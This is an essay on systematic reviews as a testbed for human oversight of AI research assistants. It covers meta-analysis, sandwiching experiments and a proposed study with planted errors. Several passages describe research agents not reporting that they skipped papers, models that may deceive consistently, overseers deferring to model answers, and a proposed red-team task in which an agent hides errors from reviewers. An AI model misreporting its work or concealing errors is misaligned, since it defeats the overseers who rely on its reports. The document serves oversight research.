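# Systematic reviewing as a testbed for overseeing AI research assistants

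## Systematic reviews and the problem of overseeing AI research

A systematic review answers a research question by finding, appraising and combining all the eligible studies, under a protocol written in advance. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) points out that most clinical guidelines trace back to such reviews. *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, in The New Republic, reports that two or three researchers typically screen tens of thousands of papers, and that a medical review takes 10 to 14 months.

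AI systems can now produce a review of several thousand records in hours. Suppose a system has gone through 2,000 records, excluded 1,970 of them, and concluded that a drug works. To check that conclusion completely, a person would have to read all 2,000 records, which is the work the system was meant to save. In practice, the person checks a small part of the system's work and decides how far to trust the rest.

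The same difficulty arises wherever AI systems do research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, observes that AI agents can produce more research, faster, so the total number of errors grows while hurried human reviewers become less likely to catch them. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge the work of AI systems that may be better than they are at the task. Many proposals split a judgement that is too hard for a person into smaller ones that a person can make, then combine the answers into an overall judgement. A systematic review is already divided into stages, and a well-run one leaves a written record at each stage.

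### The stages of a review

In an invented example, a team reviews whether a certain drug reduces the number of headache days per month in adults with migraine, compared with placebo. The team follows the rules of Cochrane, an international network of researchers that produces reviews of health care and sets detailed standards for them. Most of those standards appear in Cochrane's *Performing the review (C24-C75)*, which marks each as mandatory or highly desirable.

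The team first writes a protocol, which sets out the question, the eligibility criteria (randomized trials, adults, drug against placebo), the main outcome (headache days per month, measured at six months) and the planned analysis. *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol as a public record of the question and methods, made before the team fully knows the results. Anyone can later compare the finished review with the protocol.

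The team then searches for studies. Cochrane requires searching at least MEDLINE, Embase and its own register of trials, plus the public trial registries and the reference lists of included studies. A typical query has one set of terms for the condition, one for the drug and one for the study design. OR joins the terms within a set, and AND joins the sets. Searchers avoid NOT where they can, because it can silently remove relevant records. The team records the sources, the dates, who searched and the exact terms, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the search. The search might return 2,000 records.

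Screening means deciding which of these meet the eligibility criteria, first on title and abstract, then on full text. Twenty trials remain. The team publishes a flow diagram with the number of records at each step, and a list of the excluded studies that a reader might have expected to be included, with at least one reason for each. For records excluded on title and abstract, however, Cochrane accepts just a count, so the published record has the least detail about the stage where the system or the team excluded the most.

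In data extraction, the team copies the facts and numbers it needs from each trial into a form it has already tested. It sometimes has to calculate a number, such as a standard deviation from a reported confidence interval. The completed forms and a published table of each trial's characteristics are the record of this step, and Cochrane's editors can ask to see the forms.

A risk-of-bias assessment is a structured judgement of how far a trial's design or conduct may have distorted its result. With RoB 2, Cochrane's preferred tool for randomized trials, the review team rates each of several domains of bias as low risk, some concerns or high risk. If a quarter of the patients on a drug dropped out, for instance, the team has to judge whether those who stayed were the ones the drug helped. The team must justify each rating in writing and include the source, such as a quotation from the trial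 report.

The team then pools the results into one number and presents it in a forest plot, which has a row for each trial with its estimate and confidence interval, and a diamond at the bottom for the pooled result. Next, it rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome using GRADE, a scheme based on risk of bias, consistency between trials, imprecision, indirectness and publication bias, and documents every reason for lowering the rating. Last, it writes the conclusion, for example, that the drug probably prevents a little over one headache day a month. The abstract, main text and plain-language summary all have to agree.

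Not every review leaves this trail. Cumpston and colleagues cite a survey of 300 reviews indexed in November 2020, in which fewer than half gave any information on a protocol or registration. Cochrane's reviews, which made up only 3% of the sample, had the most complete reporting.

Cochrane requires two people to work independently at several of these stages and to agree in advance how they will settle disagreements. The rule covers the final decision on which studies to include, the extraction of outcome data and the risk-of-bias ratings. For the first pass over titles and abstracts, Cochrane considers independent work desirable but doesn't require it. The aim is to reduce mistakes and limit the influence of one person's biases. The mistakes are common enough to matter. In *Error rates of human reviewers*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) found that single reviewers got about 11% of abstract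 decisions wrong. A second reader is worth having because they work independently. Running the same AI model twice would probably help less, because agents with shared weights and training data tend to have correlated outputs, as Bowkis and colleagues note.

### The pooled estimate

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, head the first section of their chapter "Do not start here!", because a pooled number can mislead badly if the earlier stages went wrong. The calculation itself is short. Each trial i contributes an estimate of the effect, Yᵢ, and a standard error, SEᵢ, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The trial's weight is wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ², the inverse of the variance, and

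pooled estimate = Σ(wᵢ × Yᵢ) / Σwᵢ.

Of the twenty trials in the invented review, suppose three measured headache days at six months. Negative numbers favour the drug.

| Trial | Difference in headache days per month | Standard error | Weight | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 0.50 | 4 | −8 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.25 | 16 | −16 |
| C | −3.0 | 1.00 | 1 | −3 |
| Sum | | | 21 | −27 |

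The pooled estimate is −27/21, or about −1.29 days a month. Its standard error is the square root of 1/21, about 0.22, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −1.71 to −0.86.

Inverse-variance weights make the pooled estimate as precise as possible. Larger trials usually get more weight because they usually have smaller standard errors. A simple average of the three differences would be −2.0, because it would count the small, imprecise Trial C as heavily as Trial B. Treating all the patients as one study would be worse. Cochrane's *Introduction to meta-analysis* warns that this breaks the randomization, because it compares patients on the drug in one trial with patients on placebo in another.

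They also make it sensitive to small mistakes. If the person extracting the data enters Trial C's standard error as 0.10 instead of 1.00, the trial's weight rises from 1 to 100 and the pooled estimate changes from −1.29 to −2.70. The arithmetic is still correct, so only someone who goes back to the trial report, or who wonders why a small trial has such a narrow interval, will find the error.

The team also has to choose a model. The calculation above is a fixed-effect analysis, usually justified by the assumption that all three trials estimate the same effect. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to differ between trials. The results of these three trials differ by somewhat more than chance would readily explain, and the simplest random-effects method, due to DerSimonian and Laird, gives −1.72 with an interval from −2.75 to −0.68. Both estimates are calculated correctly, so which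 one belongs in the abstract depends on what the team believes about the trials.

### Sensitivity, precision and the reference standard

Now suppose an AI system screens the same 2,000 records. To score it, an evaluator needs a reference standard, a set of answers to treat as correct, which is usually a published human review. Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues (2019) used one to test a semi-automated screening tool in *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, with five professional teams screening the same 2,472 abstracts. In the invented example, the reference standard is the human team's list of twenty trials, with one record for each.

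| | In the human review | Not in the human review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System selects | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| System rejects | 2 | 1,968 | 1,970 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly eligible items that a process finds, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Information retrieval specialists and lawyers call it recall. Precision is the share of selected items that are truly eligible, here 18 of 30, or 60%. The overall share of correct decisions, 99.3%, is close to useless as a measure, because a system that rejected every record would score 99%.

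Reviewers care more about sensitivity. Cochrane tells searchers to maximize it while keeping precision reasonable, and the same logic applies to screening, because a later reader can still exclude a wrongly selected record but normally nobody rechecks a wrongly rejected one. Even so, a sensitivity of 90% doesn't show how much the missed trials would change the result. If one of the two missed trials is Trial B, the pooled estimate from A and C alone is −2.20 instead of −1.29. If both measured only other outcomes, the estimate stays at −1.29.

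Everything in the table also depends on the right-hand column being correct. If the human team overlooked three eligible trials that the system selected, the system's precision is 70%, and the human team made those three errors, not the system.

### Crisp and fuzzy stages

How much help people need to check work depends on the kind of task. Jan Leike wrote about crisp and fuzzy tasks in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in November 2024, and Bowkis and colleagues build on the distinction. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear evaluation criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, at the other end of the spectrum, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

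Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. Few people can define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they are good at judging whether a picture shows one. Bowkis and colleagues reserve "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They think breaking up a hard task helps even if some of the pieces are fuzzy, as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

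Most stages of a review mix the two kinds. The placement below is rough, and the middle rows could move with the topic.

| Stage | Place on the scale | What a checker can verify | What takes judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Syntax crisp, strategy less so | Whether the query runs and returns the same records | Which terms and databases to use |
| Pooling | Arithmetic crisp, model choice fuzzy | The weights and the sum | Whether the trials are similar enough to combine |
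| Data extraction | Mostly crisp | Whether a number matches the trial report | Which of several reported results to take |
| Screening | Mostly crisp, with a fuzzy border | Whether a trial had a placebo group | Whether an unusual population fits the question |
| Protocol | Mixed | Whether it predates the review and covers the required items | Whether the question and outcomes are the right ones |
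| Conclusion | Mixed | Whether the numbers match the analysis | Whether the wording fits the evidence |
| Risk of bias | Mostly fuzzy | Whether the quoted passage is in the report | Whether a flaw distorted the result |
| Certainty | Mostly fuzzy | Whether the team addressed all five considerations | How far to lower the rating |

*Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomised controlled trials* (Bertizzolo, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2019) compared risk-of-bias ratings for 1,604 trials that more than one Cochrane review had rated. Agreement ranged from 81% on whether the trial had generated a random sequence properly to 57% on how it had handled incomplete outcome data. In most of the disagreements examined, the two review teams had interpreted the same information differently. Often a trial report stated only that patients were "randomised", and one team rated this as low risk while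 the other rated it as unclear.

Those reviews used the tool that preceded RoB 2, but reviewers still disagree when they use RoB 2. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers applied it to 46 trials and reconciled their answers, but their judgements still differed significantly from those Cochrane had published.

The evidence on certainty ratings is more divided. *CHIMERAS showed better inter rater reliability and inter consensus reliability*, a comparison of GRADE with a rival scale, found agreement on GRADE ratings of 0.38 between individuals and 0.52 between pairs that had each first reached a consensus, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings also depended on the scale. Raters judged 11% of the reviews to have high-quality evidence under GRADE, and 54% to have high or very high quality evidence under the rival.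 *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about GRADE. Certainty probably belongs toward the fuzzy end, though how far is open to dispute.

Disagreement of this kind is good evidence that a task is fuzzy, but weaker evidence that it is hard to supervise in the sense of Bowkis and colleagues, because two teams can disagree without human judgement being systematically biased. It does limit what an overseer can learn when an AI's rating differs from the published one. When two Cochrane reviews rated the same trial on incomplete outcome data, they differed 43% of the time, so the AI's rating may be no worse than a second human team's.

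## The argument for testing oversight on systematic reviews

An experiment on oversight has to compare what the overseer concluded with what was true. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether its next model is safe, and a panel of researchers reads the system's report and approves it. The report may be correct or merely persuasive, and nobody can score the panel's decision because nobody knows whether the model is safe. So people can't tell whether an oversight method works on the tasks where they most need a good one. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training, where a developer can't measure how well a skill transfers from easy tasks to a hard one without a way to score the hard one.

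### Two kinds of substitute task

In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues suggested two kinds of substitute task for which somebody knows the answer. The first, used in a design known as sandwiching, is a task that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Non-experts oversee the AI system with whatever help the method under test gives them, and experts then decide whether they got it right. The second is research completed after the model was trained, so that people know how the project turned out and the model doesn't. Researchers could, for instance, give agents the meeting notes, drafts and code of a finished project and see how well they carry on from there. Or they could ask non-experts to solve an already solved problem with the agents' help, and vary how the team reviews its work.

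A systematic review can provide two checks on oversight at once. In the migraine example, medical students with no training in review methods could supervise the AI system, and experienced reviewers could then mark the students' decisions. If the published human review came out after the system's training ended, its results would provide a second check. This is useful because the experienced reviewers might find the AI's reasoning as convincing as the students did, but the team that wrote the published review never saw that reasoning.

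Reviews also make it easier to tell whether an overseer found the actual mistake. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), most oversight experiments have scored only whether a judge reached the right verdict on a whole answer, because accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are expensive. A judge can therefore reject a flawed answer for a bad reason and still get full marks. Part of the paper's collection consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a computer program but misidentify the actual errors. In a review, an overseer who thinks the pooled estimate is wrong can point to a trial, a number or a rating, and someone else can look it up.

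### The six premises

The argument for testing oversight on systematic reviews depends on six premises. Premises 1 to 4 concern whether an experiment could produce a meaningful score, premise 5 concerns whether partial checking might work, and premise 6 concerns whether the results would matter outside reviewing.

1. Published reviews are accurate enough to score against. Cochrane's rule that two people work independently should catch many mistakes. Doctors also rely on the results, and Cochrane's *Data and tools* describes a database that links its reviews to clinical guidelines. The doubt is how many errors remain. Suppose a human team extracted 1,000 numbers and got 40 wrong, while an AI system got 20 wrong, all different ones. The two disagree on 60 numbers, so the system scores 94% against the human team. Its real accuracy is 98%, and the team's is 96%. As systems improve, more of their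 apparent errors will be errors in the answer key.

2. Experts can settle the disagreements between a system and a published review. Here someone would have to look up 60 numbers instead of 1,000, and the trial reports are usually still available. Cochrane lets users download the results its reviewers took from each study and the reasons for each risk-of-bias rating, so an adjudicator can see what the human team relied on. That will settle most disagreements about numbers. It may not settle disagreements about risk of bias, where an adjudicator might only add another opinion. Adjudication also misses any mistake that the system and the human team both made, since they don't disagree about it.

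3. The system has not seen the answer. New reviews appear all the time, so experimenters can keep choosing ones that came out after a model's training ended. Bowkis and colleagues point out that weaker models with earlier cutoffs leave more finished research to choose from, though results on an old model may say little about a current one. A recent publication date is also weaker protection than it seems. Many reviews update earlier versions that the model may have read, and a system with web access may simply find the published paper.

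4. Experimenters can create a gap in expertise between the overseers and the experts. Reviewing takes knowledge of the medical subject and of the methods, so they can recruit overseers who lack one or both. Ought, a nonprofit machine learning lab, had something similar in mind in 2022. *The plan for Elicit* singles out tasks on which researchers can give an AI system good feedback and hired contractors can't, as a test case for future tasks on which neither group can. But the gap may be smallest at the stages that are easiest to score. A layperson can check whether a number matches the trial report about as well as a professor can. A professor knows more about risk of bias, but expert ratings vary too much to make a good answer key. The best material is probably in between, such as screening decisions that turn on medical knowledge.

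5. Checking parts of a review says something about the whole, and costs less than redoing it. A checker can concentrate on what matters most. In the migraine review, Trial B has 16 of the 21 units of weight, so rereading that one report covers about three quarters of the pooled estimate. The rejected records are harder. If a checker reads a random 300 of the 1,970 records that the system rejected and finds no eligible trial, the system could still have missed as many as 18, at 95% confidence. The human review included only 20. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that some work takes longer to check than to produce, and gives fact-checking an essay as a possible example. Reviews might turn out to be another. Even if every part passes, the parts may not add up to the conclusion.

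6. Lessons from reviews carry over to other research. Researchers in most fields also have to find evidence, judge it and combine it. But reviewers start with a settled question, an agreed set of stages and a supply of completed studies. Someone working on AI alignment may have none of these, and may also have to combine findings that share hidden assumptions, which Bowkis and colleagues consider a central problem.

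The fifth premise also assumes that people actually do the checking. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a review system with mandatory human checkpoints, notes that researchers rarely test whether the users of such systems trust output they haven't checked. An experiment that counts every click on "approve" as a check would overstate how much oversight took place.

### Reviews compared with other testbeds

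Researchers could study oversight on many other tasks. The table compares reviews with four of them, and the entries are rough.

| Task | Known answer | Visible intermediate steps | Share of judgement | Real consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | Approximate, from published reviews | A written record at most stages | Mixed | Clinical guidelines |
| Code | Yes, where tests cover the behaviour | The code itself | Low for correctness, higher for design | Often direct |
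| Formal proofs | Yes, a program checks the proof | Every step | Very low once people agree on the statement | Mostly indirect |
| Forecasting | Yes, but only after the event | Whatever the forecaster writes down | High | Sometimes large |
| Question answering | Yes, on benchmarks | The written reasoning, if there is any | Usually low | Usually none |

Code and formal proofs have the most reliable answers. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) points out that someone who suspects a security flaw can try to exploit it, and someone who has copied a program can compare its outputs with the original's. Proofs are even easier to check. Anthropic reports that its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in the programming language Lean. Lean checks every step, so people only need to check that the formal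 statement means what they think it means. This is ideal for getting correct proofs but a poor way to study human oversight, because the software does the difficult checking.

Forecasting involves more judgement than reviewing, and its outcomes are hard to dispute, but a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If a system gives a drug trial a 30% chance of failing and the trial fails, the forecast may still have been good. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Elicit co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller suggests grading the process instead. The grader would see only the data sources and hypotheses the system considered, not the final number, and would judge whether that process should lead to a good forecast. This requires some idea of what a good process looks like, which Cochrane's standards already give reviewers.

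Question answering is convenient for testing oversight because each item is short and has a settled answer. The collection from Recchia and colleagues includes medical exam questions, graduate-level science questions and questions about Lojban, a constructed language, many with expert notes on where a solution goes wrong. Most of these solutions are short, though, and unlike a systematic review, they can't show how a poor search at the start of a long project affects everything after it.

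For research agents in general, the written record may be the most useful of the four properties. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that try to do research from start to finish, argues that the main question has shifted from whether an agent can complete a task to whether anyone can check the result. It compares agents by what a reviewer can inspect, such as their code, their logs and the points where people stepped in. Systematic reviewers drew up a similar list for their own work long ago.

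Some reviewers who use AI now keep more detailed records than Cochrane asks for. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews the research on SMOTE, a technique for training models on unbalanced data. Claude agents did many of the steps, and a table in the paper lists those steps, how the team checked each one and what the check found. For these checks, an AI session built a web page that showed every item with the agent's decision, its reason and the relevant passage, and recorded the human authors' decisions. Pages like these make checking much faster. But an AI system picked the passages, so a checker who reads only the page won't notice what the AI left out.

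### Ought and the case for supervising process

The idea of using literature reviews to work on oversight goes back at least to Ought. In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out the lab's reasoning in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train the whole system on the quality of its final results. At the other, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each one. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

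Their main example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person follows the steps of a small systematic review, except that if they find no suitable papers, they relax the question and search again. Ought regarded literature review as a task where people can expect correct answers only if the process is good.

Ought preferred to supervise process for two reasons. For many important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy decades ahead or doing alignment research, nobody can collect enough outcomes to train on. And when developers do train on a measured outcome, a capable enough system will eventually have an incentive to game the measure. But Ought wasn't sure process supervision would prevail. Developers can almost always improve any one metric by training the whole system on it, and in computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way had already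 replaced more structured ones.

Elicit was Ought's attempt to put the idea into practice. Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022) gives three reasons for starting with literature reviews: the field already had well-developed methods, researchers have to understand existing work before they can extend it, and they wanted help with this most. The first version combined about ten subtasks, and more than 1,500 people a month were using it by spring 2022. Dividing the work let the team improve one step at a time, but didn't make the steps reliable. In a discussion under *The plan for Elicit*, the team estimated the rate of misrepresentations at about 10% and called that unacceptable. Ought (2023) announced in September that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, which took most of the staff and had raised $9 million.

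Ivan Vendrov raised the main objection in a reply to the 2022 post, doubting that systems built from understandable steps stay understandable as they grow. Vendrov argued that someone who knows what outcome a system was optimized for, and in what environment, can probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Inputs that make the trained system fail are probably also easier to generate automatically, and so easier to guard against. Because people can supervise only so much, Vendrov thought they might do better to spend that effort specifying the outcome.

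A later post, *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, objects that the steps a system writes down don't show how it came up with them, even if it follows them exactly.

For a review, Vendrov's suggestion would mean spending less time rereading screening decisions and more time designing tests of the finished product. A tester could list the trials that any competent review of the topic must include, or compare the pooled estimate with a large trial published later. But a system could pass such tests without doing the work. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Stuhlmüller describes asking several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked afterwards how many they had analysed, some replied that they hadn't done all 100, which a person who read only the final analysis wouldn't have noticed. This was an informal test by Elicit, which sells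 an alternative. Its agent writes its plan as a short program, and the software then runs every step on every paper.

Elicit's founders have become less certain about the best way to check a model's work. Stuhlmüller now considers it an open question how much to rely on checking outputs and how much on checking process. Byun says that going through a model's steps in order is inefficient and doesn't scale, and would rather test how much the findings change when the inputs do. Experimenters could compare the two approaches on systematic reviews. They could give two groups of overseers the same number of hours, have one group check the steps and the other test the finished review, and count how many of the errors already known to experts each group finds.

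## Sandwiching experiments with less expert overseers

An experiment that counts the errors overseers find needs someone who knows more than the overseers do. Sandwiching provides this by using a task at which the AI system is more capable than the non-expert overseers but less capable than experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that builds on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, sets out the rules. The experts only score the result at the end and can't help the non-experts during the experiment, even through books or notes they wrote earlier.

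Cotra used medical advice as an example. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a lot of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, and stop when they believed they had succeeded. Clinicians would then check the advice. If it was bad, the researchers would change the method and start again, until they had one that worked on the first attempt. Nobody will be able to do the clinicians' check for a system that is better than every expert.

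### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment with a chat model of 52 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Five people answered questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions up to professional level. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 alone.

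| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored much higher than either the model alone or people working without it, but the result is weaker than it looks. The averages leave out one person from each group because these two scored 84% and 89% alone, too high to count as less expert than the model. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that dropping them makes it harder to see cases where the model's help fails. They also told participants the right answer after every question, which no real overseer can count on. Participants also became overconfident. When their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

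### Deference that looks like oversight

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the transcripts and suggested a less encouraging explanation. On MMLU, people who talked to the model more did worse. In the conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On QuALITY, where nobody could know the story in advance, the number of messages made no significant difference.

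This evidence is indirect, because people probably also talk longer about hard questions, which would produce the same pattern. But the strategy would certainly raise scores. Suppose a person is certain of the answers to 40 questions out of 100, is right about all of them, and defers to the model on the other 60. If the model is right 80% of the time on both sets, the person gets 40 + 48 = 88 right. The model alone would get 80, and the person alone would get about 55 by guessing among four options on the 60. Yet the person catches none of the model's 12 errors on those 60 questions. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the score rises to 97, but the person still misses every error on the 60. The person would also accept every deliberately wrong answer the model gave on those questions.

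Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-answer questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Few participants could answer them on their own. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The model's direct answers were right on three of the four. Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

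Participants got 55% right before talking to the model. Afterwards, they got 69% right without the paired arguments and 73% with them. The model alone scored 75%, so participants who hadn't seen the arguments would have done better by always copying its answer. Those who had seen them did better on the questions the model got wrong. This result matters more for oversight, but the team hadn't planned that analysis.

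In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, the participant still reached the right one. In 20 of these, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it from several angles. Such questioning is real oversight, but it depends on the model being inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues doubt that it would work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

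The main experiment gave people much more time. The team hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, they stated how likely they thought each answer was, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and updated their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right; it scored 75%. Half also received a list of six things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

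The lists didn't help. People who had them got 73% right, compared with 74% for people who didn't. Experts who reviewed the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. That difference disappeared in the second wave, when the team added a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but that wave had only 39 people.

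More worryingly, after 20 minutes of trying to check the model's answer, people were more confident in it than before, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many treated a failure to find anything against the answer as evidence for it. One participant, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Ten other people did the same task with web searches and no AI, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers did harm, but it's hard to argue that the answers helped.

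Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods on two-choice questions. Both models are far behind current ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, but overseers are also more tempted to defer to them. The team recommends comparing every new oversight method with "open consultancy", in which the model argues for its preferred answer and the overseer decides. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges overseeing a frontier model had beaten that baseline.

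### The share of the expertise gap recovered

To compare oversight methods across tasks, researchers need a measure that takes account of how hard each task is for the overseers. One option is the share of the expertise gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided).

If non-experts find 30% of the errors in a review unaided and 60% with help, and experts find 80%, the share of the gap closed is (60 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 0.6. A value of 0 means the help made no difference, 1 means it brought the non-experts up to the experts' level, and a negative value means it made them worse. Bowkis and colleagues mention a similar metric, "performance gap recovered", from research on training strong models with weaker supervision.

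The same formula gives 0.55 for MMLU and 0.63 for QuALITY in the 2022 experiment, but copying the best automated answer every time would have given 0.26 and 0.41. The expert scores are also unreliable, because the MMLU figure is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure to use in the formula. In the example of the person who knows 40 answers, if experts score 95%, the share recovered is (88 − 55)/(95 − 55), or 0.825, which looks like excellent oversight even though the person caught no errors on the 60 questions where they needed help. Detection rates avoid this problem because they count only the system's mistakes. But an overseer who marks everything as wrong detects 100% of the errors, so experimenters also have to report false alarms. The share recovered also becomes unstable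 when the gap between non-experts and experts is small. If non-experts find 70 out of 100 errors and experts find 75, finding three more errors raises the share from 0 to 0.6.

### A design for a whole review

Nobody appears to have published a sandwiching experiment on a whole systematic review. The closest studies leave out one of the levels or cover only one stage. In *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (2025), nine medical experts used an AI system to redo 15 published reviews, at about an hour and a half each, and experts scored the results against the originals. No non-experts took part. *Usable Is Not Enough* had 63 people try a review system, and 35% of them reported high trust in its summaries and reports without further checking. This self-reported trust doesn't show how many errors they would have caught. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support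 Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included a study of reviewers verifying the output, but only for risk of bias.

In a full experiment, an AI system could carry out twelve reviews of drug trials and hand them over with the usual written records, plus a reason for every study it rejected on title and abstract. The non-experts would be 100 medical students who have never worked on a review. Each would oversee four reviews, with four hours for each. They would have to mark every error they find, say what is wrong, and decide whether to accept each review's conclusion.

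The experiment needs two groups of experts, each made up of experienced reviewers working with clinicians who know the subject. One group prepares the answer key. The other does the same task as the students, in the same four hours, to show how many errors an expert would find. The groups must be separate because people who had prepared the key would find every error.

Some errors would be the system's own, and the experimenters would plant others. The system's own errors are more realistic, but someone has to find them. If the experts check only what the students flagged, they will miss the errors that no student caught, and every measured detection rate will be too high. So the experts would have to check at least a random part of each review from scratch. Planted errors avoid this work because the experimenters know where they are. In the migraine example, where the correct pooled estimate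 is −1.29 headache days a month, they might plant the following errors:

| Stage | Planted error | What earns credit | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The query lacks one of the drug's names, so Trial A never appears | Naming the missing term or the trial | −1.12 |
| Screening | The system rejects Trial B for a plausible but false reason | Showing that the trial is eligible | −2.20 |
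| Data extraction | Trial C's standard error is 0.10 instead of 1.00 | Giving the correct number | −2.70 |
| Risk of bias | Trial A gets a low-risk rating with a genuine quotation, but the system leaves out the passage on dropouts | Finding the passage | −1.29 |
| Conclusion | The wording is firm although the certainty is low | Pointing to the certainty rating | −1.29 |

The experimenters would have to carry each change through the rest of the review. If they altered Trial C's standard error but left the old pooled estimate in place, a student could find the error by redoing the calculation, without opening the trial report.

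Three of the five errors are deliberately omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. Litvak had created the seven that they all missed by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder test, in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research and another team looks for them with AI help. For example, the agent could write a convincing reason for rejecting Trial B and make sure nothing else in the review contradicted it.

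The students would be split at random into four groups of 25:

- One group gets the finished review, its records and the trial reports. Its results are the unaided score.
- Another can also question the system about its work, which is close to open consultancy.
- A third gets a list of suspected errors from a different developer's model.
- The last judges a sample of records and trials before seeing what the system decided.

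The last group is included because of confirmation bias. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people and AI systems made worse decisions together when the person saw the system's answer before trying the problem. One of their participants found that asking the model for separate facts first made it easier to avoid being led into a wrong answer.

For each stage, the experimenters would count the errors the student found and the false alarms. For the conclusion, they would record whether the student accepted it and how likely the student thought it was that the drug prevents at least one headache day a month. A student who finds more errors won't necessarily judge the conclusion better. One student might find four of the five errors in the table but miss the rejection of Trial B, which changes the result by almost a day, while another might find only that error. Four of the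 twelve reviews should contain no planted errors, or students will learn that they can score well by rejecting everything.

Adding reviews would be better than adding students. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, results varied about three times as much from question to question as from person to person, so a study with many overseers and only a few errors would mostly measure how hard those errors were to find. The students would work 1,600 hours in total. At $50 an hour, close to what Recchia and colleagues paid, this comes to $80,000, not including the cost of the experts.

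### Whether novices are really worse

The design fails if medical students oversee reviews as well as experts do. The best evidence of a gap between them comes from screening. In *Title and Abstract Screening and Evaluation in Systematic Reviews (TASER)* (Ng, Pitt and colleagues, 2014), 58 medical students screened the same 650 records for a Cochrane review on cooling patients with brain injuries. The students had no experience with reviews and received a one-page summary of the protocol. Their median sensitivity ranged from 47% to 67% across four screening tools. No student found all 14 eligible articles. Fifty-three students picked one of these articles, while only one student picked another.

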